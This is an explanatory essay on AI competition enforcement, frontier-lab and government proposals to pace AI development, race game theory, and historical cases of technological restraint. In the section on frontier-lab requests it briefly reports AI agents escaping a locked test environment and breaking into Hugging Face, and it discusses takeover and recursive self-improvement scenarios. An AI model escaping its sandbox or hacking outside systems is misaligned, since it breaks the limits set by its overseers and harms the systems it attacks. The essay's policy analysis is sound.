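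Italy's competition authority opened an investigation in July 2025, alleging that Meta had imposed its AI assistant on WhatsApp users "without any prior request", according to escadas in *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. That allegation resembles the complaint of someone who just wants to send messages. But the authority was concerned that Meta could use WhatsApp's enormous audience to win the market for AI assistants without having the best one. Giving rival assistants equally prominent buttons might address that concern but annoy the user more.

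At the time, people could also use other companies' assistants through WhatsApp, including OpenAI's ChatGPT. These companies used WhatsApp's business service, which lets businesses exchange messages with customers. On October 15, 2025, Meta changed the service's terms to exclude AI companies whose main product was an assistant. The ban took full effect on January 15, 2026, and left Meta AI as the only general assistant in the app.

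On December 24, before the ban took full effect, the Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025) announced an order for Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy immediately while the investigation continued. The order preserved rivals' access to WhatsApp but didn't require Meta to let users remove its own assistant.

The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, opened its own investigation in December 2025. In March 2026 Meta let other assistants return for a fee. Teresa Ribera, who runs the Commission's competition policy, said that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain and that Meta's ban therefore continued in practice (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

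On June 9, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms in place before October 15. The Commission had imposed such temporary measures only once before under its current rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest. The Commission could fine Meta up to 10% of its annual revenue for ignoring it.

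*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta called the decision "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal. Meta objected that OpenAI and other huge companies would get free use of a product that many European businesses pay for. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission's full decision, published later, rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified the ban, and that the fee had restored real access. The decision is provisional, and the Commission has not yet ruled on whether Meta broke the law.

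### Whose choice do these measures protect?

| Measure | Who gets a choice | What they can choose | What it does for a user who wants no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK publisher rule | Websites | To keep their content out of Google's AI | May make summaries rarer if many sites refuse |
| Proposed UK choice screen | Searchers | Which search service or AI assistant to use | Makes it easier to find a service with less AI |
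| Italian and EU orders on WhatsApp | AI companies and people who want their assistants | To offer or use a rival to Meta AI | Nothing directly |

Ribera said the WhatsApp order would let Europeans choose an assistant "without that decision being made for them", but that choice doesn't include having no assistant. She also hoped that many of Europe's roughly 6,700 AI startups would take advantage of the order, so the Commission is trying to increase the number of AI products on WhatsApp, which Meta's ban would have kept at one.

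Added assistants such as ChatGPT are easier to refuse than Meta's own, though. Each is a contact that people will hardly notice if they never message it, while Meta AI has a button on everyone's screen.

As in the Copilot cases, the authorities had not decided to slow the spread of AI, so Google and Meta haven't overridden such a decision. Competition authorities look for harm to competition or unfair treatment by a powerful company. The laws they enforce don't directly address the complaint of a person who would prefer less AI, whichever company provides it. The Commission's order also shows that a government can speed up the deployment of AI while restraining one of the companies deploying it.

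### Companies that offer less AI

Competition does not always spread AI, because some companies try to win customers by leaving it out or making it optional. In August 2025 the browser company Vivaldi said it would not add a chatbot or AI summaries to its browser. The search engine DuckDuckGo lets people turn off its AI features and offers a separate web address where they are already off. Kagi, a search engine funded by subscriptions, shows an AI answer when the user asks for one.

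In December 2025, the new chief executive of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Firefox would become an AI browser, and many users objected. Two months later, Mozilla compromised by releasing a version with a single switch that blocks all of Firefox's generative AI features. The switch also blocks any features Mozilla adds later, so users don't have to refuse again after each update. But it doesn't control websites, and a Firefox user who searches with Google can still get an AI Overview.

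No good public count exists of the people who turn AI off. Market shares give a rough idea of how many people these companies can reach. The web-traffic firm StatCounter put Firefox at between 2% and 3% of browser use worldwide in 2025, and DuckDuckGo at less than 1% of searches. Kagi had a little over 50,000 paying members. These figures include many people who chose the products for privacy or other reasons, and leave out those who hide AI Overviews on Google's own pages.

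In January 2026, DuckDuckGo invited the public to vote for or against AI, and about 90% of the more than 175,000 votes were against it. People who dislike AI had the most reason to take part and share the link, so the result is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. Holding the vote does suggest that DuckDuckGo saw an advantage in advertising that its users can turn AI off.

These customers matter more to a small company than to a large one. Suppose 5% of searchers dislike AI enough to consider leaving Google, and a fifth of them move to a small rival. A rival with 1% of the market would double in size, while Google, with about 90%, would lose roughly one user in 90. Competition can therefore give people a way to avoid AI without putting much pressure on the biggest company to offer one.

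Google faced stronger pressure to add AI to search than to leave it out. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google had reason to fear that people would take their questions to chatbots. That helps explain why it added AI, but not why it didn't include an off switch, which could have kept users who didn't want AI as well as those who did. The company may have thought too few people would leave to justify one. A switch would also have reduced the number of AI users Google reports to investors and made the product harder to maintain.

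Refusing AI is even harder in messaging than in search. A person can change search engines alone, but someone who leaves WhatsApp for Signal, a free messaging app with no AI assistant, has to persuade family, friends and perhaps a child's school to move too. Ignoring Meta's AI button is much easier, so Meta can keep it there even if a large share of users would remove it.

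## Would governments make a slowdown binding?

Competition authorities can change how companies offer AI, but only a new law or treaty could limit how fast they develop it. In 2026, many of the people asking governments to prepare for such limits worked at frontier labs, and their requests became more specific between June and November.

### What the people building AI asked for

In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's group for studying AI's effects on society, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that Claude was producing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. People were still better at choosing which problems to work on. If models learned to do that too, they could design their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and people might lose control of the result.

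Favaro and Clark thought an effective slowdown would probably be good, but that one only careful developers joined could leave everyone less safe. So they asked for the option to slow down or pause, but didn't ask anyone to use it yet. They saw verification as the main obstacle. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, they use general-purpose equipment, and a developer that kept going in secret could take the lead. The United States and the Soviet Union found ways to verify a ban on some nuclear missiles, but Favaro and Clark noted that such systems took decades to build.

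In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter urging Washington to back international work on the technical and political means of pacing automated AI development. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among them. The signers wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is the problem in the two-company game. But they didn't ask for a speed limit, and signing didn't commit their employers to anything. OpenAI backed the effort, saying that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

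A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that the agents which broke into Hugging Face had first escaped from a locked test environment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities.

In September, Amodei dropped the "may" and wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He argued that AI was speeding up its own development and that a more capable group of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. His plan began with the embedded evaluators that Anthropic accepted on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress", with government help where competition law prevented this.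 Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the call. Their support didn't commit them to a particular limit, because Amodei hadn't proposed one. He also stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

On November 30, Amodei outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, as well as embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit on AI that improves AI, pace frontier development as a whole, and let the government block risky training. He still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

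Anthropic also slowed itself down a little before any law or rival required it to. According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 8% in early trading on the news. In Gan's model of the race, arriving six weeks late lowers a lab's chance of beating an equal rival only from 50% to about 47%.

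### How much would a waiting period slow development?

Amodei proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. The effect of the wait depends on how much that model speeds up research. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every 182 days and keeps using the previous model for research while it waits.

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old one | Progress lost with a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
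|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| 3 times as fast | 5% | 22% | 33% |

In the first row, 182 days with the new model produce as much research as 273 days with the old one. With a 90-day wait, the lab gets the equivalent of 90 + (92 × 1.5) = 228 old-model days, which is 16% less.

The wait matters more as AI takes over more of the research, so it works best against the runaway self-improvement that Amodei fears. It would do little to slow progress from human researchers or from buying more chips. A lab could also release many small improvements and argue that none was a much stronger model.

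### Could companies simply agree not to build?

Sacks replied to the companies that they could agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made the point more sharply in June, in a post that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced. He suggested that the lab with the best model promise not to use it for frontier research, while giving everyone else access. The lab could do this immediately, without a treaty or an agreement that might break competition law. Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement, but he thinks a company that wants to should start with itself.

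The frontier would still move under Howard's rule, although he thinks it would stand still by definition. A rival could use the leader's model to build a better one and take first place. The rule would stop progress only if every new leader accepted it in turn, and the first that refused could keep the lead. Its real benefit is that it would prevent one lab from using its own best model to pull further and further ahead. The rule also shows a gap between what Anthropic said and did in June, when it was calling for the option to slow down while using its best model to speed up its own research. The company's 14-day wait in November was a small step toward Howard's rule.

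The exchange weakens the companies' excuse for not slowing down. They can't bind their rivals without a law, but they can slow their own development, publish the terms and invite others to match them.

### Would rules protect the largest companies?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes its regulation to serve itself. His objection is strongest against rules with a high fixed cost. If testing, audits and evaluators cost each developer $200 million a year, a lab with $50 billion of revenue would spend 0.4% of it, while a startup with $1 billion would spend 20%. Some startups would give up, leaving the established labs with fewer competitors.

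A law can avoid much of this by covering only the biggest developers. A waiting period might help smaller ones, because the company with the best model loses the most from waiting to use it. Limiting every company's rate of progress would suit the leader better, since it would tend to keep companies in their current order.

Karpf (2026), who studies politics and technology, noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei proposed pacing when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. But Karpf also thinks that a few unrestrained companies racing for customers and investment are "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", and that the people running them shouldn't choose their own rules. On that view, suspicion of Amodei's motives is a reason for Congress to write a tougher law than he wants.

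### What Anthropic asked Congress for

Anthropic gave critics good reason for suspicion in October, when Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it proved to a court that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).

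That might work in an emergency, but it would be little use for pacing AI development. As METR's review of Anthropic showed, experts can think a model is probably safe and still be unable to rule out a disaster. A government lawyer could not easily use that uncertainty to prove an imminent risk. By the time the government had proof, the company might already have used the model to build the next one.

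In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the journalist Hashim (2026) compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. He found the draft much weaker and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. He also worried that passing a weak law would use up Congress's willingness to act.

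Anthropic's draft AI safety bill didn't require evaluators to have a license, and it would have overridden some state laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, wrote that Anthropic was used to being seen as the safety-minded lab and was now on the defensive.

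The draft contains specific terms, so it is better evidence than an essay of what Anthropic would accept. But it may not show what the company most wanted, because a lobbyist who expects Trump to reject strong rules might offer weak ones that could pass. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei publicly proposed a legal speed limit and a power to block training. The October bill will look more like a failed compromise than Anthropic's real position if the company includes both in its next draft.

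### The White House prefers a promise

Trump's administration has mostly tried to remove limits on AI companies. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although the Senate had voted 99 to 1 earlier that year to let states keep regulating AI.

Trump responded to the calls for a slowdown on September 29, 2026, by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The one-page document includes four layers of controls and audits and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. The companies also promised to work to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

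None of these promises limits how fast a company can develop AI, and a company that broke them would face no legal penalty. Sacks presented the accord as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

At the White House that day, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump was more open to some oversight. He was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*), but he didn't say who would sit on it or what it could order a company to do.

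Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January after the November elections, according to Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. They could pass a law, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. A binding federal slowdown before 2029 would therefore need either Trump's signature or a lot of Republican votes. Amodei's plan hasn't yet attracted that kind of support. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described its reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

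### Campaign money on both sides

In 2025, people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the largest individual donations to MAGA Inc., a political committee supporting Trump. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave it a combined $25 million. The Brockmans and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee that began with more than $100 million in commitments and opposes AI regulation it considers excessive.

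Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Leading the Future's backers had initially promised five times as much.

The position of OpenAI's leaders is less clear. Altman backed a slower pace in September, while Brockman's donations helped people who oppose binding rules. The two men may disagree, or both may want a slowdown that the companies run themselves.

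Donors could prevent a law by helping to elect candidates who already oppose regulation, or by making other politicians afraid to support it. If a politician dropped a bill because donors threatened to fund an opponent, that would be a clear override, but such threats seldom leave a public record. Trump also has his own reasons to oppose a slowdown, including the rivalry with China and the fast growth of the AI industry. The donations are much stronger evidence of what the donors wanted than of any change in politicians' views.

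### California's attempt to set a speed

California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest frontier AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Ziosi (2026) argued in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI policy around the world. But the law concerns transparency, and a company can obey it without slowing down.

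On December 8, 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced Senate Bill 27, which would slow development directly. It would limit the share of computing power that a very large developer could spend on frontier research and impose a waiting period like the one Amodei proposed. Both limits would begin on April 1, 2027, and from July a state agency could restrict progress in other ways. The bill doesn't yet specify the share or the length of the wait.

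*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) identifies ways around the bill. The team supports the bill and advised one of its sponsoring organizations, so it had no reason to exaggerate the weaknesses. Its main worry is that both limits cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model below that threshold may be better than the older, larger models a company would otherwise have to use during the wait. The company could then automate its research with the smaller model and obey the law without slowing much.

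A frontier lab could also let a startup do research with the lab's newest model. The startup's work wouldn't count toward the lab's limit, and the lab might still get the results. Independent checks of how developers use their computing power wouldn't begin until October 2028, 18 months after the limits start.

The maximum penalty also depends on a percentage that has been left blank. For each day of each violation, a company would pay up to $1 million or that percentage of its yearly global revenue, whichever is greater. A lab with $67 billion of revenue that broke one rule all year would pay at most $365 million at the $1 million rate, or about half a percent of its revenue. If legislators set the percentage at 0.1%, the maximum would be more than $24 billion. A lab might accept the first penalty to win the race, but probably not the second.

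Lifland and colleagues think the bill could gain a year or so, on a quite optimistic estimate. They also fear it will come too late, because their median forecasts for an AI that surpasses human AI researchers fall between May and late 2027, and legislators seldom move that fast. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

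### If America slowed down, would China win?

Vance made the China argument in a *New York Times* interview in May 2025. Asked whether the government would pause AI if it became dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans could end up under the power of Chinese AI. An American law can't stop a Chinese lab, so this objection applies even to a law that every American company obeys.

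Models of the race between countries differ on how strong it is. In one from the research organization RAND, the incentives favor acceleration. In another from May 2026, a country's self-interest can favor a moratorium. A small example shows that a minor change can reverse the result.

Suppose each of two countries can race to powerful AI or hold back. A country that wins gains 10, and the other loses 10. If both race, each has an equal chance of winning. A catastrophe costs each country 100, whoever causes it. If both hold back, each gets 0. Neither can see what the other is doing.

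| Chance of catastrophe if one country races | If both race | When a country should hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | Never |
| 10% | 15% | If it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is below 20% |
| 15% | 20% | If it thinks that chance is below 65% |
| 15% | 30% | Always |

In the first row, a country that races alone can expect a payoff of (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 100) = 4.5, so it races even if its rival has stopped. In the second row, racing alone is worth −1, so holding back is worthwhile, but only for a country that is fairly sure its rival has done the same. The more dangerous the race, the less sure a country needs to be. In the third row, America should hold back even if it thinks China is slightly more likely than not to be cheating.

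The result also depends on how bad it is to lose. An official who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe will accept a large risk of catastrophe to prevent that victory. If winning is worth 10, racing against a country that has stopped makes sense until the chance of catastrophe reaches about 9%. If winning were worth 100, the limit would be 50%. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about a moratorium.

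Verification can help countries in the second or third row, because it lowers each side's estimate of the chance that the other is cheating. In the first row, both sides would race even with perfect information, so a treaty would need penalties or rewards as well as inspectors.

### Is there a finish line?

The example assumes that one country wins, but an AI race may have no outright winner. A country six months ahead might just have better models for six months. That lead could still bring it large gains in trade or war, but its rival could catch up. How well hospitals, factories and armies used AI might then matter more than who trained the best model first. If being first were worth only 2 instead of 10, racing against a country that had stopped would be a mistake once the chance of catastrophe passed 2%.

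Recursive self-improvement is the best reason to expect that the AI race can be won, because a country whose AI rapidly improved itself might gain a lead that nobody could close. The Internet Governance Project's *anthropic tries to revive the ai pause* (2026) disputes the idea that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If that is right, countries have less to gain from racing, but the danger that led Anthropic to ask for a slowdown is also smaller.

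Politicians who say that China could win forever by building self-improving AI first are assuming a technology powerful enough to be very dangerous to its own builders. If they dismiss that danger, they should also expect a lead in AI to be worth less.

### How far behind are China's labs?

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. A short slowdown would therefore shrink America's lead, but not necessarily eliminate it.

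The lead also depends on where Chinese progress comes from. In September, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. One American official told Reuters that Washington saw this as the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one reason among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). If the official is right, an American slowdown would also slow Chinese labs, because they would have less to copy. The same happens in Gan's model of two rival countries, where the follower gets most of its early progress from the leader.

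Chip controls could give America more time. Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, but since November 19 the United States has required licenses for many such arrangements. Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That delay would be much longer than the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's plan.

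That estimate assumes a complete loss of access, but the controls don't fully block access. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the Senate on December 3 that he now believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled. Controls may also encourage China to make better chips of its own, and they give its government a reason to distrust American offers to slow down together. Amodei nevertheless wants to keep the controls while seeking an agreement on safety. He has a commercial interest in that policy, because it holds back Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

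The China argument is much stronger against a long American halt than against a modest slowdown. A country with a lead of some months can wait a few weeks between models and stay ahead, but it would lose that lead if it stopped for years while its rival kept going.

### When a government punishes restraint

Governments can also make it costly for a company to limit how its technology is used. Early in 2026 Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of military work.

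Rivals made the penalty easier to impose. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). Nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged them to resist military pressure to loosen their limits. If every frontier lab had insisted on the same terms, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or do without the best models.

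The courts have disagreed about whether the government went too far. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and as of mid-November the ruling still stood.

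The majority's reasoning could apply to a slowdown, though the dispute wasn't about one. A lab that withheld a new model from the military during a pause, or disabled one it had come to think dangerous, would also be using its influence over its models. Its directors would have to expect the government to object. Anthropic kept its limits despite the punishment and still sold shares to the public, so a rich company can survive it, but one that depended on military contracts might have given in.

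### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

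The words "where appropriate" let each company decide when to invite outsiders in. Anthropic had already promised more by accepting embedded evaluators. The alerts could be more useful, because companies that learn of one another's accidents may come closer to agreeing about the danger, but a developer could report every incident and still keep racing.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Even a strict version would have left out the two governments with the most power over frontier AI, and its signers would have had to slow down while Google did not. Two weeks later, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks.

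During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. Like the Paris Call, it would let countries learn of an accident without obliging them to slow down afterward.

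## Has opposition stopped profitable technologies before?

No government had forced AI companies to slow down by December 2026, but people have stopped or delayed other technologies, some with a lot of money behind them. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) argued that slowing a technology out of caution is common and that economic forces are weaker than people think. One of her examples is vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

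Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases in which a technology was delayed, restrained or abandoned, though many still need study. Maas argued in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people underestimate how often restraint happens because they remember the weapons that countries built and forget the ones they planned but never built.

A technology can also stop for reasons unrelated to caution. To tell whether opposition outweighed the profit motive, we need to know who made the decision, what they gave up and what their rivals did.

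### Gene splicing and human cloning

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, creating bacteria that carried genes from cancer viruses. No law backed the request, but laboratories in other countries followed it too, and nobody is known to have ignored it. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to restart most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments.

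The gene-splicing pause lasted seven months and cost very little, because no company yet sold anything made with the technique. Genentech, the first major company in the field, opened in 1976. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the insulin gene used carrier DNA that the government had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved DNA. The government's rules stayed in force after this breach, partly because it paid for much of the research and could withdraw its grants. It began relaxing them in 1979 because the feared accidents had not happened, so competition didn't override the original decision.

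Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning people and asked private companies to hold off. Dozens of countries later banned it. The United States never passed a national ban, but nobody has produced evidence of a cloned baby.

A human cloning clinic would have had few customers, since most people who want children have other options. The risk of failure would also have been very high, as Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Companies do clone dogs, for about $50,000 each, because buyers want them and society tolerates the failures.

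Grace considers genetic changes to human embryos a better example, because countries barely pursue them even though the changes could make a country more competitive and there is no explicit agreement against them. When a Chinese scientist edited the genes of babies, China imprisoned him. The fear that a rival country will always go ahead was wrong in that case.

### Supersonic airliners and nuclear power

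The American supersonic airliner involved much more money. Boeing was designing it, the federal government was paying most of the development cost, and airlines had reserved 122 of the planes. Opponents objected to the noise, the possible damage to the atmosphere and the expense. In March 1971, after the government had spent about $1 billion, both houses of Congress voted to end the funding, the Senate by 51 to 46.

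Supporters had warned that foreigners would take the market, much as politicians now warn about China and AI. Britain and France carried on, and their Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 of the planes entered airline service, and the two countries lost money. A 1973 American ban on civilian supersonic flights over land had closed many possible routes. Congress could stop the American project with one vote because Boeing wasn't willing to pay for the plane on its own.

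Nuclear power was already a working industry when American utilities canceled more than 100 planned reactors, including every one they ordered between 1974 and 1978. They then ordered no more for about 30 years. Many of the cancellations came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected, interest rates were high, and building costs had risen far above the estimates. Protesters and stricter safety rules added to the costs, but it is hard to say how many of the canceled reactors would have been built without them.

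The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island is a clearer case of politicians stopping a project that investors had already paid for. Its owner had finished building it, at a cost of about $6 billion, but the county and the state refused to take part in the evacuation plan it needed for a full license. In 1989 the owner agreed to close the plant without ever having run it commercially.

France, meanwhile, built enough reactors to supply about 70% of its electricity. This put little pressure on Long Island, because American utilities don't lose customers to French ones. Americans could also get electricity from coal and gas, though air pollution from coal killed many people. AI has since helped weaken American restraint on nuclear power. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which gave its owner a reason to restart it.

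### Modified crops and facial recognition

European Union governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998, when many shoppers and supermarkets were rejecting them. American corn growers estimated that they were losing about $300 million a year in exports. The United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. By then the EU had started approving crops again, but mainly for import.

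Trade pressure ended Europe's formal freeze on genetically modified crops, but most European fields still don't grow them. Farmers there grow only one type of modified corn, mostly in Spain. Since 2015, national governments have been able to ban the cultivation of even approved crops, and many have. The German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States in 2012. Farmers in the Americas kept planting modified crops, and Europe imports large amounts of their soy to feed its animals.

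American technology companies made a smaller sacrifice in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Over four days, IBM said it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until a national law regulated the technology. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely.

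Amazon was earning very little from police. One sheriff's office in Oregon paid it about $7 a month. Police could still buy facial recognition from companies such as Clearview AI, which specialized in it and did not intend to stop selling it. The large companies have mostly kept their promises, but those promises were narrow. In 2023 IBM won a British government contract worth about $70 million for a biometrics system that was expected to include face matching. IBM said this was not the general-purpose facial recognition it had given up.

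### How much do these cases prove?

The Shoreham and European crop cases support Grace's claim that people can refuse a technology despite the money behind it. The other cases support it less, because the people who stopped gave up little or avoided a loss. The same doubt applies to many entries on longer lists. In the essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas attributes the early decline of electric cars to drivers who found gasoline engines more masculine and wanted cars for touring, but the short range of early batteries could explain it at least as well. Maas acknowledges that it is often hard to establish why a project ended.

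Grace also argues that if advanced AI would probably destroy its makers, they have no more economic reason to build it than to build a useless machine. But a company that doesn't build it would still suffer from a rival's disaster, which is why firms still race in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

Lists of successful restraint also don't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has counted the attempts. A total of 160 successes would be a rate of 80% if people had seriously tried to restrain 200 technologies, but only 8% if they had tried to restrain 2,000. Failed attempts are easy to miss because people seldom remember the opposition to a technology that everyone uses.

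Some well-known attempts at restraint have failed. In 1949 a committee of American scientists advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead a few months later, largely because the Soviet Union might build one. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then evaded it by secretly expanding its own program.

Countries have sometimes shown restraint even when a technology had military value. By Maas's count, they undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. But many of these countries could rely on a nuclear-armed ally, and the strongest powers kept their weapons. This history is therefore better evidence that followers will give up a race than that leaders will. AI is also useful to far more people than nuclear weapons are, and it earns money at every stage of its development. Maas notes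 that restraint was easier in the past when a technology needed years of work before it had any profitable use, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it, and considers these conditions absent or weaker for AI.

Public dislike has grown since Maas wrote that in 2022, and it has had the most effect on the buildings where AI runs.

### Voting against data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centers, and supporters of restrictions won all but one. Bonatesta (2026) counted 40 wins in 41 measures in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Lundry (2026) counted 46 in 47 in *Data Center Doldrums*, using a broader list that included rules on large developments that didn't mention data centers. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters chose to overturn the council's rezoning of 546 acres for data centers,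 even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

These results match the polls. According to Lundry, NBC's exit poll found 76% of voters opposed to a data center in their community. CBS also found 76%, including 62% of Republicans. Earlier surveys of the general public found less opposition. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, found that 49% opposed new data centers in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. A June Ipsos poll found that 59% would oppose one within 10 miles of home, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. These figures don't establish a trend because the surveys, like the polls on AI's pace, differ in wording and sample.

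Opposition to data centers rises as they get closer to home. Lundry reports that New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, while 52% opposed them in their state and 65% in their own town. At least a quarter of these voters opposed a data center in their town without opposing them across the country. But some people want a wider halt. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

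Most opponents of data centers don't seem to be trying to slow AI. In a national survey that OpenAI paid for, 23% of voters named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, and 15% named harms from AI. A town worried about its bills might accept a data center that paid for its own power plant, even if that sped up AI. A national majority says AI is moving too fast and might want a decision to slow it. Votes against data centers are not that decision, though they could slow AI anyway by making computing power scarcer.

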